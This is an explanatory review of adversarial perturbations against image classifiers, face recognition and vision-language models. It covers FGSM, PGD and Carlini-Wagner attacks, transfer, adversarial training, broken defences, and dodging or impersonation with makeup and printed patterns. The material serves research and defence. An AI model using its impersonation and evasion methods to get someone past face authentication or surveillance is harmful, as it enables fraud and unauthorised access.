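# Adversarial perturbations, makeup and wearables against image classifiers and face recognition

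## How a camera system finds and recognises a person

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an image, or to the scene in front of a camera, that makes a computer vision model give a wrong output. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. Some perturbations are noise in an image file, too faint for a person to notice. Others are things people wear, such as makeup, printed eyeglass frames or patterned clothing.

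Face recognition unlocks phones and authorises payments, so security researchers want to know how an impostor could get past it. Other people want to avoid being recognised. In *SoK*, a review of tools for avoiding recognition, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) point to Clearview AI, which collected over three billion photographs from public sources and built a face search system from them without the consent of the people pictured.

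Both groups have to deal with face recognition systems that run several separate programs in sequence. A perturbation that makes one program fail can leave the others working.

### From the lens to a match

Suppose a camera above a station entrance photographs a woman as she walks in, and the system's operator has an older photograph of her on file.

A camera's lens slightly distorts the picture, its sensor adds noise, and its processor fills in missing colour values, corrects the white balance and compresses the result. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, point out that a pattern on someone's face or clothes has to survive all of this before it reaches a recognition model. Early printed patterns, whose designers had not modelled the camera, lost much of their effect in this process. A change to the finished file does not go through these steps.

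Next, a detector finds the face and draws a box around it. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the system drops boxes that score too low. RetinaFace and MTCNN are common detectors; older systems often used Viola-Jones, which searches for simple patterns of light and dark areas.

The software then aligns the face by estimating five landmarks (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth) and rotating, scaling and shifting the face until they fall as near as possible to fixed positions in a template. It crops the result to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels. This process can make a perturbation much less effective. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) tested 1,000 photographs carrying noise from MI-FGSM, a standard method for computing perturbations. When they shrank the whole photograph to the size the recogniser accepts,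 as many published evaluations do, the noise prevented a match in 54.8% of attempts. When they detected, aligned and cropped the faces in the same photographs, as working systems do, the figure was 24.4%. Most of the loss came from resampling the pixels onto a different grid, and little of it from cropping away the background. The success rate of a second method, which concentrates its changes on the face, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. Including the alignment step when computing the MI-FGSM noise largely avoided the loss, and the noise then worked in 74.6% of attempts on aligned faces.

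The recogniser, a neural network, then turns the aligned crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. The network is usually trained on millions of labelled photographs to place embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. According to Wenger and colleagues, many companies and government agencies buy or license a trained network instead of building one. The operator has already run the woman's older photograph through such a network and stored the embedding with her name.

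What remains is a comparison. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

the product of the two lists, entry by entry and summed, divided by their lengths. It runs from -1 to 1, and a higher value means that the two embeddings point more nearly the same way. If the score exceeds the decision threshold, the system reports a match.

The woman could therefore try to alter either photograph. She can alter the old one only if she has control of it before the operator collects it. She can alter the new one by changing her appearance at the station, but the change has to work in one pass, in whatever light there is.

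### Classification, detection and recognition

Several kinds of model can process the same frame. An image classifier gives the whole picture one label from a fixed list, such as "bus" or "dog". A person detector draws boxes around human bodies without identifying them, and a face detector does the same for faces. A face recognition system compares a face either with a single stored face, as when a phone checks for its owner (one-to-one verification), or with every face in a database (one-to-many search).

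A jumper whose pattern hides the wearer from a person detector does not cover the face, so a face detector running on the same frame can still find it. Noise that shifts an embedding may not move the detector's box. Defeating the face detector stops the later steps, so *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (2016) concentrates on detection. Its other reason is social. If a photo-sharing site detects a face but cannot recognise it, the site may ask the uploader's friends who it is.

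A human operator can sometimes recover a face that the software missed. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the UK Police National Database's search software, which lets an operator mark the eyes by hand and run the search again. The evaluators did this for 28 photographs, some of which had first failed with an "eyes not found" error.

Search also requires a far more accurate recogniser than verification does. An explainer by Biometric Update, a trade publication, defines a false match in verification as accepting two different people as one, and a false non-match as rejecting two pictures of the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has received more than 350 algorithms for its verification test, as Biometric Update reported in March 2026, and by default compares them at a false match rate of one in a million.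 At that rate, a search through 180,000 photographs, with one comparison each, would produce 0.18 false matches on average, or one wrong candidate every five or six searches. Operators of large databases therefore either raise the threshold or have people check the results, and the choice matters a great deal to anyone trying to avoid a match.

### Two ways to change a picture

A digital perturbation changes pixel values in an image file after the camera has taken the picture. A physical perturbation changes what is in front of the camera, with paint, an object, fabric or light. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the two standard forms as equations. The first is

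x' = x + δ,

where x is the original image, x' the adversarial example and δ a grid of small numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The change can fall anywhere in the file. To keep it faint, researchers cap its size. A cap of 16/255, for instance, means that no colour value moves by more than 16 steps on a scale of 255.

The second form is

x' = (1 − M) · x + M · p.

Here M is a mask, equal to 1 inside a chosen region and 0 outside it, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The pattern p, which can have any colours, replaces the photograph inside the region and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers call such a region a patch. An eyeglass frame or a sticker on a hat is an example, since the wearer controls only that small area of the scene.

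The equations do not correspond exactly to digital and physical attacks. Anyone can paste a patch into an image file, but success there is only weak evidence that a printed patch will work, because printers cannot reproduce every colour, paper bends, and the camera alters the image. Designers of worn patterns often use expectation over transformation, optimising a pattern for its average effect over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions.

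An attacker may aim for dodging or impersonation. Dodging means not being recognised as oneself, so the perturbation has to make the new picture less similar to the wearer's stored face. Impersonation means being recognised as a particular other person, so the perturbation has to make the picture more similar to that person's face. Wang and colleagues rate impersonation as the greater threat in general, because it can let someone into an account or a building.

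How a designer computes the perturbation depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the designer has the model's parameters and can calculate how the output responds to each pixel, adjust all the pixels slightly to move the output in the desired direction, and repeat. With black-box access, the designer doesn't have the parameters but may be able to submit pictures and read the scores. A common approach in this case is to compute the perturbation on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

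Transfer can be much weaker than it first appears. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the MI-FGSM noise on three modern recognisers that had not been used to compute it. The noise prevented a match in 40.9% of attempts on whole, shrunken photographs, but in only 1.9% on aligned faces.

### A worked example with a threshold

Suppose two ordinary photographs of the woman at the station have a similarity score of 0.72, and the system's threshold for a match is 0.40. She adds a perturbation that lowers the score to 0.45. This large drop covers 0.27 of the 0.32 between her original score and the threshold, but the perturbation still fails because 0.45 is a match.

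If the operator raises the threshold to 0.50, the same perturbation succeeds. The higher threshold makes impersonation harder, though. A stranger whose perturbation raises the similarity to the woman's stored face from 0.10 to 0.45 passes at the old threshold but fails at the new one.

| Picture compared with the woman's stored face | Score | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
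| The woman, no perturbation | 0.72 | match | match |
| The woman, trying to dodge | 0.45 | match | no match |
| A stranger, no perturbation | 0.10 | no match | no match |
| A stranger, trying to impersonate her | 0.45 | match | no match |

The most common measure in this field is the attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. If a hundred pictures behaved like the woman's, the dodging success rate would be 0% at the first threshold and 100% at the second, even though the perturbation was the same. A published rate therefore means little without the threshold, and the shift in the similarity score is also useful.

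Real thresholds vary widely between models. Parlayıcı and colleagues calibrated four recognisers common in research so that each would wrongly accept 1% of pairs of different people. On aligned faces, the thresholds were 0.179, 0.271, 0.288 and 0.467. Scores from different models are therefore not comparable, and a score of 0.45 means nothing without knowing which model produced it. The team also found that many papers used one set of thresholds copied from earlier work. On whole photographs these were too low and wrongly accepted 2.3% to 5.4% of pairs of different people. A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder, and impersonation easier, than it is. When the team reran AMT-GAN, which digitally adds makeup to a photograph, with a corrected threshold, its impersonation rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1%.

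The operator of the police software faces the same trade-off. The National Physical Laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 photographs. A correct match here means the software returned the right person, and a false positive means it returned someone when the person searched for was not in the database.

| Threshold | Searches with a false positive | Searches with a correct match |
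| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

At 0.90 the software missed about 8% of people who had made no attempt to hide. Any test of a dodging method therefore needs control photos of the same people without the perturbation. Otherwise, the system's ordinary misses will be counted as successes for the method.

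Without any threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, although the rules for most of the pictures allowed sunglasses and sunhats. Investigators normally search this way. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, the NIST report on one-to-many search, explain that investigators effectively set the threshold to zero and look through a list of candidates themselves. In thousands of the report's test searches, the correct photograph came first with a score that a stricter system would have rejected. So if the woman in the example lowered her score to 0.35, she would escape an automatic alert at 0.40, but she could still be first on an investigator's list if nobody else in the database scored higher.

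Some British police forces use a threshold of 0.6 when they scan passers-by with live face recognition, and the system disregards lower scores, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The people scanned have no say in the threshold and usually no way of finding out what it is. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe how police chiefs raised the threshold for searches of the national database after learning that these searches produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

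### Judging a method

A digital perturbation has to be added to the image file before it reaches the system, which people can do with their own uploads but not with footage from a station camera. A worn perturbation requires control only of one's own appearance, though in practice it may also depend on distance, angle and light. Wenger and colleagues note that most privacy tools are also built on the assumption that the operator is processing faces in bulk and has no special interest in the person using the tool. They expect current tools to fail against an operator who is looking for a particular person.

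The designer of an adversarial pattern must know about the target system's detector, alignment step and threshold as well as its recogniser. A pattern made with full access to one recogniser may have no effect on another, and the owner of a commercial system can replace the model without telling anyone.

The number of participants also matters. A thousand video frames of one researcher test only one face, and the result may not apply to other people because faces differ in how close they lie to others in the database. The success count also depends on how success is defined. Parlayıcı and colleagues, for example, score a dodging attempt as successful when the detector finds no face, which is fair for an automatic system but too generous where an operator can mark the eyes by hand.

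Faint noise in an image file may go unseen, but Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* that a worn pattern has to be visible enough for a camera to record it. The wearer may therefore attract more attention from people than they avoid from the machine. A scarf or a mask is a cheap alternative that also hides a face, so a computed pattern is only worth the trouble if it works where a covering would be forbidden or would draw more stares than the pattern does.

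## Pixel-level noise against image classifiers

An image classifier is the simplest target for an adversarial perturbation because an attacker who adds noise to the finished file has no camera, face detector or alignment step to get past. Researchers developed much of the mathematics of these attacks on classifiers. The same methods work on a face recogniser if the attacker optimises the similarity between two embeddings instead of the classifier's error.

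### The first examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network classified correctly, chose a wrong label for each, and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label. The search minimises

c · ‖x − x'‖² + loss(x').

The first term is the squared distance between the original picture x and the changed picture x'. The second is the network's loss for the chosen label, which falls as the network becomes more confident in that label. The constant c sets the balance between the two. Szegedy and colleagues ran L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, for several values of c and kept the picture closest to the original that the network gave the chosen label. In one set, photographs of different things looked unchanged to a person, but the network labelled them all "ostrich".

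Random noise had to be far stronger to do comparable damage. Many of the changed pictures also fooled other networks, including some with a different design and some trained on different pictures. Researchers at first suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear or had overfitted their training data, but neither idea explained why separate networks made the same mistakes.

### The fast gradient sign method

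In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the search for adversarial noise with a single calculation. Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they added noise of size 0.007, GoogLeNet labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's number scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the noise pattern alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence.

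The method starts from the loss J(x), a number that is small when the network confidently gives the right label and large when it is wrong. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture. The gradient g = ∇J(x) lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises, and one backward pass through the network computes all of it. For a small change δ,

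J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

If no value may move by more than ε, the attacker can choose the best δ for each value separately. Where g is positive, the best choice is +ε, and where g is negative, it is −ε. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

δ = ε · sign(∇J(x)).

The noise raises the loss by about ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). To get a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the noise from the loss for that label and subtracts it from the image instead of adding it.

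### A linear classifier worked by hand

Consider a classifier that looks at four pixels and decides whether they show a handwritten 7 or a handwritten 3. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive score means 7. Suppose the weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2, and the pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The score is

(2 × 0.8) − (1 × 0.3) + (3 × 0.5) − (2 × 0.4) = 2.0.

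The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns this into 88% confidence in "7".

To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 0.01 from each pixel with a positive weight and adds 0.01 to each pixel with a negative weight. The pixels become 0.79, 0.31, 0.49 and 0.41, and the score falls by 0.08 to 1.92. The drop equals 0.01 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 8, and it lowers confidence only to 87%.

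Now suppose the picture has 784 pixels, like the 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits in MNIST, and every weight is +2 or −2, so the weights are no larger on average than before. Suppose also that the picture again scores 2.0, because most of the positive and negative contributions cancel out. The attacker's changes all lower the score, so they add up to a drop of 0.01 × 2 × 784 = 15.68.

| Pixels | Typical shift from random changes of ±0.01 | Shift from chosen changes of ±0.01 | New score | Confidence in "7" |
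| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.92 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 784 | 0.56 | 15.68 | −13.68 | 0.0001% |

The effect of random noise grows with the square root of the number of pixels, while the effect of chosen noise grows in proportion to the number of pixels. At 784 pixels, chosen noise is therefore 28 times as effective. A 299 by 299 pixel colour photograph, the input size of the widely used Inception v3 network, has 268,203 values to change.

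A real linear classifier behaves similarly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST, and it misclassified 1.6% of the original test images but 99% of them after FGSM noise was added at ε = 0.25. This ε is large, a quarter of the full brightness range, but people can still read the digits easily because MNIST images are almost purely black and white. At the same ε, a small neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

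### Projected gradient descent

FGSM treats the network as if it were linear around the original picture. In reality the gradient changes as the picture does, so the direction that was best at the start may be poor by the end of a large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it a standard test. It works as follows:

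1. Start from a random picture within the permitted distance of the original.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value one small step in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
4. If a value is now further from the original than the cap allows, put it back at the cap. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

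Suppose a pixel has a value of 100, on a scale of 0 to 255, and the cap on changes is 8. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, steps of 2 take it to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. MI-FGSM, which produced the face noise in the previous section, is a similar method that also carries over some of the direction of earlier steps.

PGD climbs the loss from its starting point, so it could get stuck on a low peak and miss a nearby picture with a much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five pictures. The runs ended in different places, but their final losses were similar. The team concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better. The runs could still have missed a rare, much higher peak.

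### Measuring the size of a change

FGSM and PGD cap the largest change to any single value, known as the L∞ norm. Two other measures are common. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm counts how many pixels changed, regardless of the size of each change.

These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, has 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of 0.03, an L2 distance of about 1.7 and an L0 distance of 1,024 pixels. Turning one black pixel white gives an L∞ distance of 1, an L2 distance of about 1.7 and an L0 distance of 1 pixel.

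None of these distance measures captures what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use all three in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but say that none perfectly matches human perception. A cap is also meaningless if it is too loose. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every value by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture uniformly grey, which no classifier could label correctly. A small cap excludes anything a person could wear, so designers of worn patterns use a mask instead.

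### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD does as much damage as it can within a fixed cap. Carlini and Wagner's method finds the smallest change that produces a chosen label. In its L2 version it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where f measures how far the network still is from giving the target label t:

f(x') = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x')ᵢ − Z(x')ₜ , −κ ).

Z stands for the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Suppose the logits are 6 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", no other label scores higher than 4, and the attacker wants "dog". Then f is 2, and it falls as the gap between the two logits narrows. If κ is 0, f stops falling when they are equal, and from then on the search only makes the change to the image smaller. If κ is 5, the search continues until the logit for "dog" is 5 higher, which requires more distortion but makes the network more confident in the wrong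 label.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensure this with a change of variable, x' = ½(tanh(w) + 1), and search over w instead. Because tanh only returns values between −1 and 1, any value of w gives a valid picture.

The search also needs a suitable value of c, ideally the smallest that changes the label, because a larger one distorts the picture more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner looked for it by binary search, trying 20 values with 10,000 optimisation steps each. That comes to 200,000 steps for one picture, compared with a single step for FGSM, although they found that 1,000 steps per value usually came close to the best result. They then rounded each pixel value to a whole number from 0 to 255. Because a perturbation this small can disappear in the rounding, they repaired the picture if necessary by changing one pixel value at a time.

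Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the loss function f. The worst, cross-entropy, produced distortions about three times as large as the best, and it was the loss that earlier researchers had used most often. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 misclassify photographs by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value.

### Why classifiers have this weakness

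Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are vulnerable to these perturbations because they are nearly linear. Designers build them largely from linear parts to make them easy to train, so small changes add up much as they do in the worked example. Carlini and Wagner found supporting evidence when they gradually blended an original picture into its adversarial version. The logit of the target label rose in nearly a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that is confident only near patterns it has learned. It misclassified 55.4% of FGSM digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. However, such models generalise poorly, and the team could not train deeper versions well.

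Near-linearity explains how tiny changes can have a large total effect, but it does less to explain why a classifier responds to such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns exist in the photographs and predict the label, even though people don't use them.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it matches the label on average, meaning that the mean of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the mean stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier will use both robust and non-robust features.

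"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which researchers took each training picture, say of a dog, and picked another label at random, say "cat". They added faint noise until an ordinary classifier classified the picture as a cat, then labeled it "cat". To a person, the resulting collection looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new classifier on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original collection. The noise must have contained something that helps to identify real cats.

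In a second version, the new label followed a fixed rule, so that all pictures of dogs might be labelled "cat". A classifier that learned the visible shapes would get every ordinary dog wrong, but the new classifier still got 43.7% of untouched photographs right. The researcher Gabriel Goh found that visible features could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random version. The second version deals with this objection because, with a fixed rule, visible features can only lower the score.

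The experiment is strong evidence that some adversarial noise, though not necessarily all of it, works through real patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that use no such patterns and from which a new classifier learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as weaknesses specific to one set of network weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the non-robust patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

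The two explanations are compatible. A nearly linear network can add up thousands of faint signals, and many of those signals may be real properties of the photographs.

### Why noise transfers

An attacker without access to the target model relies on transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that transfer works because networks trained for the same task end up resembling the same linear classifier, so noise that fools one also fools the others. They made adversarial digits on a deep network and tested them on a simple linear model. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. With a radial basis function network in place of the linear model, the figure was 54.3%.

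Ilyas and colleagues argue that noise transfers because different networks learn the same non-robust features. They trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, whose noise came from the network ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from this noise were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, which also fits this account.

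Averaging several models is a weak defence. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks and attacked the combination with noise computed on one of them. The combination misclassified 87.9% of the pictures, compared with 91.1% when they computed the noise on all twelve.

An attacker can improve transfer, the chance that noise computed on a surrogate model also fools the target, by aiming for a more confident mistake. In the Carlini-Wagner method, this means raising κ. But transfer also depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, and on any processing, such as face alignment, before the picture reaches the target. Printing and photographing a picture also alters the noise. People who alter their photographs before posting them online rely on transfer, because they cannot inspect the recognisers those photographs will meet.

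### Adversarial training and its cost

The most direct defence is to train the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, using a new mixture of clean and altered digits at each step. This cut the error rate on FGSM digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two trials.

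Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a contest between two optimisers:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's parameters, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The inner part finds the permitted noise that most increases the loss for each picture, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss under that noise. In practice, PGD generates the noise. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2, with the noise capped at 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, so every training step needed seven extra gradient calculations.

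An ordinary network of the same design got 95.2% of clean test pictures right. The adversarially trained network scored as follows:

| Test pictures | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Clean | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinary network | 86.0% |

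Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about eight percentage points, and the network still failed on more than half of the pictures under the strongest attack. Mądry and colleagues described this robustness as significant but "still far from satisfactory". The last row is encouraging for defenders, because noise computed on an ordinary network had almost no effect on the adversarially trained one.

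Ilyas and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because adversarial training stops a network from relying on patterns that are predictive but fragile, which leaves it with less information to use. They also describe artificial cases in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the loss depends on the task. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training reduced the error rate on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

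Adversarial training works better on larger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained against PGD sometimes gave every picture the same label, although it could learn the task from clean pictures. The protection also depends on the noise cap used in training. Their MNIST network resisted noise up to its cap of 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above that level. Printed eyeglass frames change pixels by far more than such caps allow, so defending against them requires different training examples.

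### Defences that failed

A defence can look strong if it is tested only against weak attacks. In an adaptive evaluation, the evaluator guards against this by assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works and designing an attack specifically for it.

FGSM training is an early example. Mądry and colleagues found that when the cap is large, a network trained on FGSM noise learns to resist that noise but not PGD. The 17.9% error rate from 2014 therefore shows how well the network resisted FGSM, but is weak evidence of how it would perform against a stronger attack.

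Defensive distillation failed more dramatically. Its designers trained one network in the usual way, used its softened probabilities as the labels for a second network, and deployed the second. In their tests, this cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks later succeeded against distilled networks on 100% of the pictures. Distillation had pushed the output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradients calculated from them nearly vanished, so the earlier attacks could not find the adversarial examples that still existed. Carlini and Wagner's formula uses the logits, where the gradient is still usable. They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by computing high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and transferring them to the distilled one.

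In 2017 the same two researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues reported that many newer defences could still be broken, even though their designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attack was strong, including in tests of face recognition.

### Current robustness scores

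RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests all defences in the same way so that they can be compared. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, and its main test allows changes of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-10 pictures. The score, robust accuracy, is the share of pictures that the network still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench lists more than 120 models, and it also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders, in case a defence resists AutoAttack but not other attacks.

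RobustBench's documentation gives 59.5% for a 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page gives three later scores on the same test, though its list is much shorter than the leaderboard. Mądry and colleagues' figure is for the same cap but comes from their own PGD test, which is probably easier to resist than AutoAttack.

| Model | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
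| --- | --- |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 (20-step PGD) | 45.8% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 59.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 70.7% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 71.1% |

The improvement is real but slow. Even the best network in this table misclassifies more than a quarter of the pictures, which are tiny photographs from only ten classes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that noise can often reduce a classifier to random guessing even on tasks where it is normally more accurate than people. A model's accuracy on clean pictures is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy under attack.

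### Vision transformers and vision-language models

The models in the table are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut the picture into square tiles and compare them with one another. Vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, often contain a vision transformer as their image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. CLIP, an influential example, places pictures and written descriptions in the same embedding space. It can classify a photograph without special training by finding the description with the closest embedding, much as a face recogniser finds the closest stored face.

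*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (August 2026) computes noise using only the image encoder. This takes less computation because the attacker does not need to calculate gradients through the much larger language part. The models tested were still open to manipulation. *T-VSS* (2026) also describes vision-language models as highly vulnerable, even though they can handle tasks they were not trained for.

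Adversarial training is still among the most effective and widely used defences, according to *AGFT* (2026), but it is resource-intensive for models of this size because it usually requires labelled data, a constant supply of new adversarial examples and retraining a large network. *T-VSS* instead proposes a defence that works while the model is in use.

The amount and kind of training data also seem to matter. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) aligned adversarially trained image encoders with CLIP so that they could work with text. The most robust were two very large encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, which had trained on adversarial examples made from web images and captions before further training on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Medium-sized encoders without that first stage did worse. However, the test allowed changes of only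 1/255, an eighth of the cap in the CIFAR-10 table.

Small caps are common in this research. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) trains its defence against changes of 1/255 and tests it at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. One test applies 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 to a vision transformer with 16-by-16-pixel tiles, using eight image datasets that were not part of the training. Another uses two of the attacks in AutoAttack to check that the defence is not merely hiding its gradients, as distillation did. The defence beat its competitors in the AutoAttack tests on photographs of pets and of textures. Its scores are not comparable with those on RobustBench, because the images, the number of classes and the caps all differ.

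### Why evaluation is getting harder

In *Position*, a paper first released in February 2025, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that research on attacks and defences is losing its ability to measure progress. They call small pixel changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, even though it is unusually easy to study. The size of the changes has an explicit limit, wrong labels are easy to count, and gradients guide automated attacks to damaging inputs.

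Attacks on large language models have none of these advantages. Researchers disagree about which answers are harmful, and they often use another language model as the judge, which can also make mistakes or be attacked. There is no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Text is made of discrete symbols, so gradients are a poor guide for finding attacks, and people still find better ones than automated methods do. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

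Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better than older ones, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. They also respond to the argument that researchers have simply moved on from artificial puzzles to real security problems. They see value in demonstrating real vulnerabilities, but want researchers who seek scientific understanding to choose narrow problems with clear definitions, as those who studied pixel noise did.

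Vision-language models are easy to attack through their image input, but the results are hard to score. Pixel values are numerical, so an attacker can use gradients to alter an image, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with the panda. The model may answer with a paragraph instead of a label, so someone has to decide whether the attack succeeded if, for example, the paragraph describes the panda correctly and then calls it dangerous.

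## Printed images and objects photographed by a camera

A printed pattern passes through a printer and a camera before it reaches the classifier, unlike the noise in the previous section, which was fed in directly from an image file.

### Photographing printed noise

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether adversarial pixel noise still works after an image is printed and photographed. They added noise to photographs from ImageNet, printed the clean and altered versions on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor lighting, pointing it roughly straight at the page. Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and cut out the pictures. The team then classified these pictures with Inception v3, the network they had used to compute the noise.

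They compared FGSM with two methods that take many small steps. The "basic iterative" method is like PGD but starts from the original picture. The "least-likely class" method moves the picture towards the label the network gives the lowest probability, so the network might label a dog as an aeroplane rather than as another breed.

The table shows how many of the successful adversarial pictures Inception v3 still misclassified after they were printed and photographed. The caps are on the 0 to 255 scale.

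| Method | Cap 16 | Cap 8 | Cap 4 | Cap 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 87.5% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 38.9% |
| Basic iterative | 59.6% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 28.3% |
| Least-likely class | 27.8% | 13.7% | 9.7% | 17.9% |

Least-likely-class noise reduced accuracy the most on the image files but the least on photographs of the printouts. At a cap of 16, it cut the network's accuracy on the files to 1.0%, while accuracy on the photographs was 60.0%, compared with 71.1% for photographs of the clean versions. With FGSM noise, accuracy was about 36% on both files and photographs.

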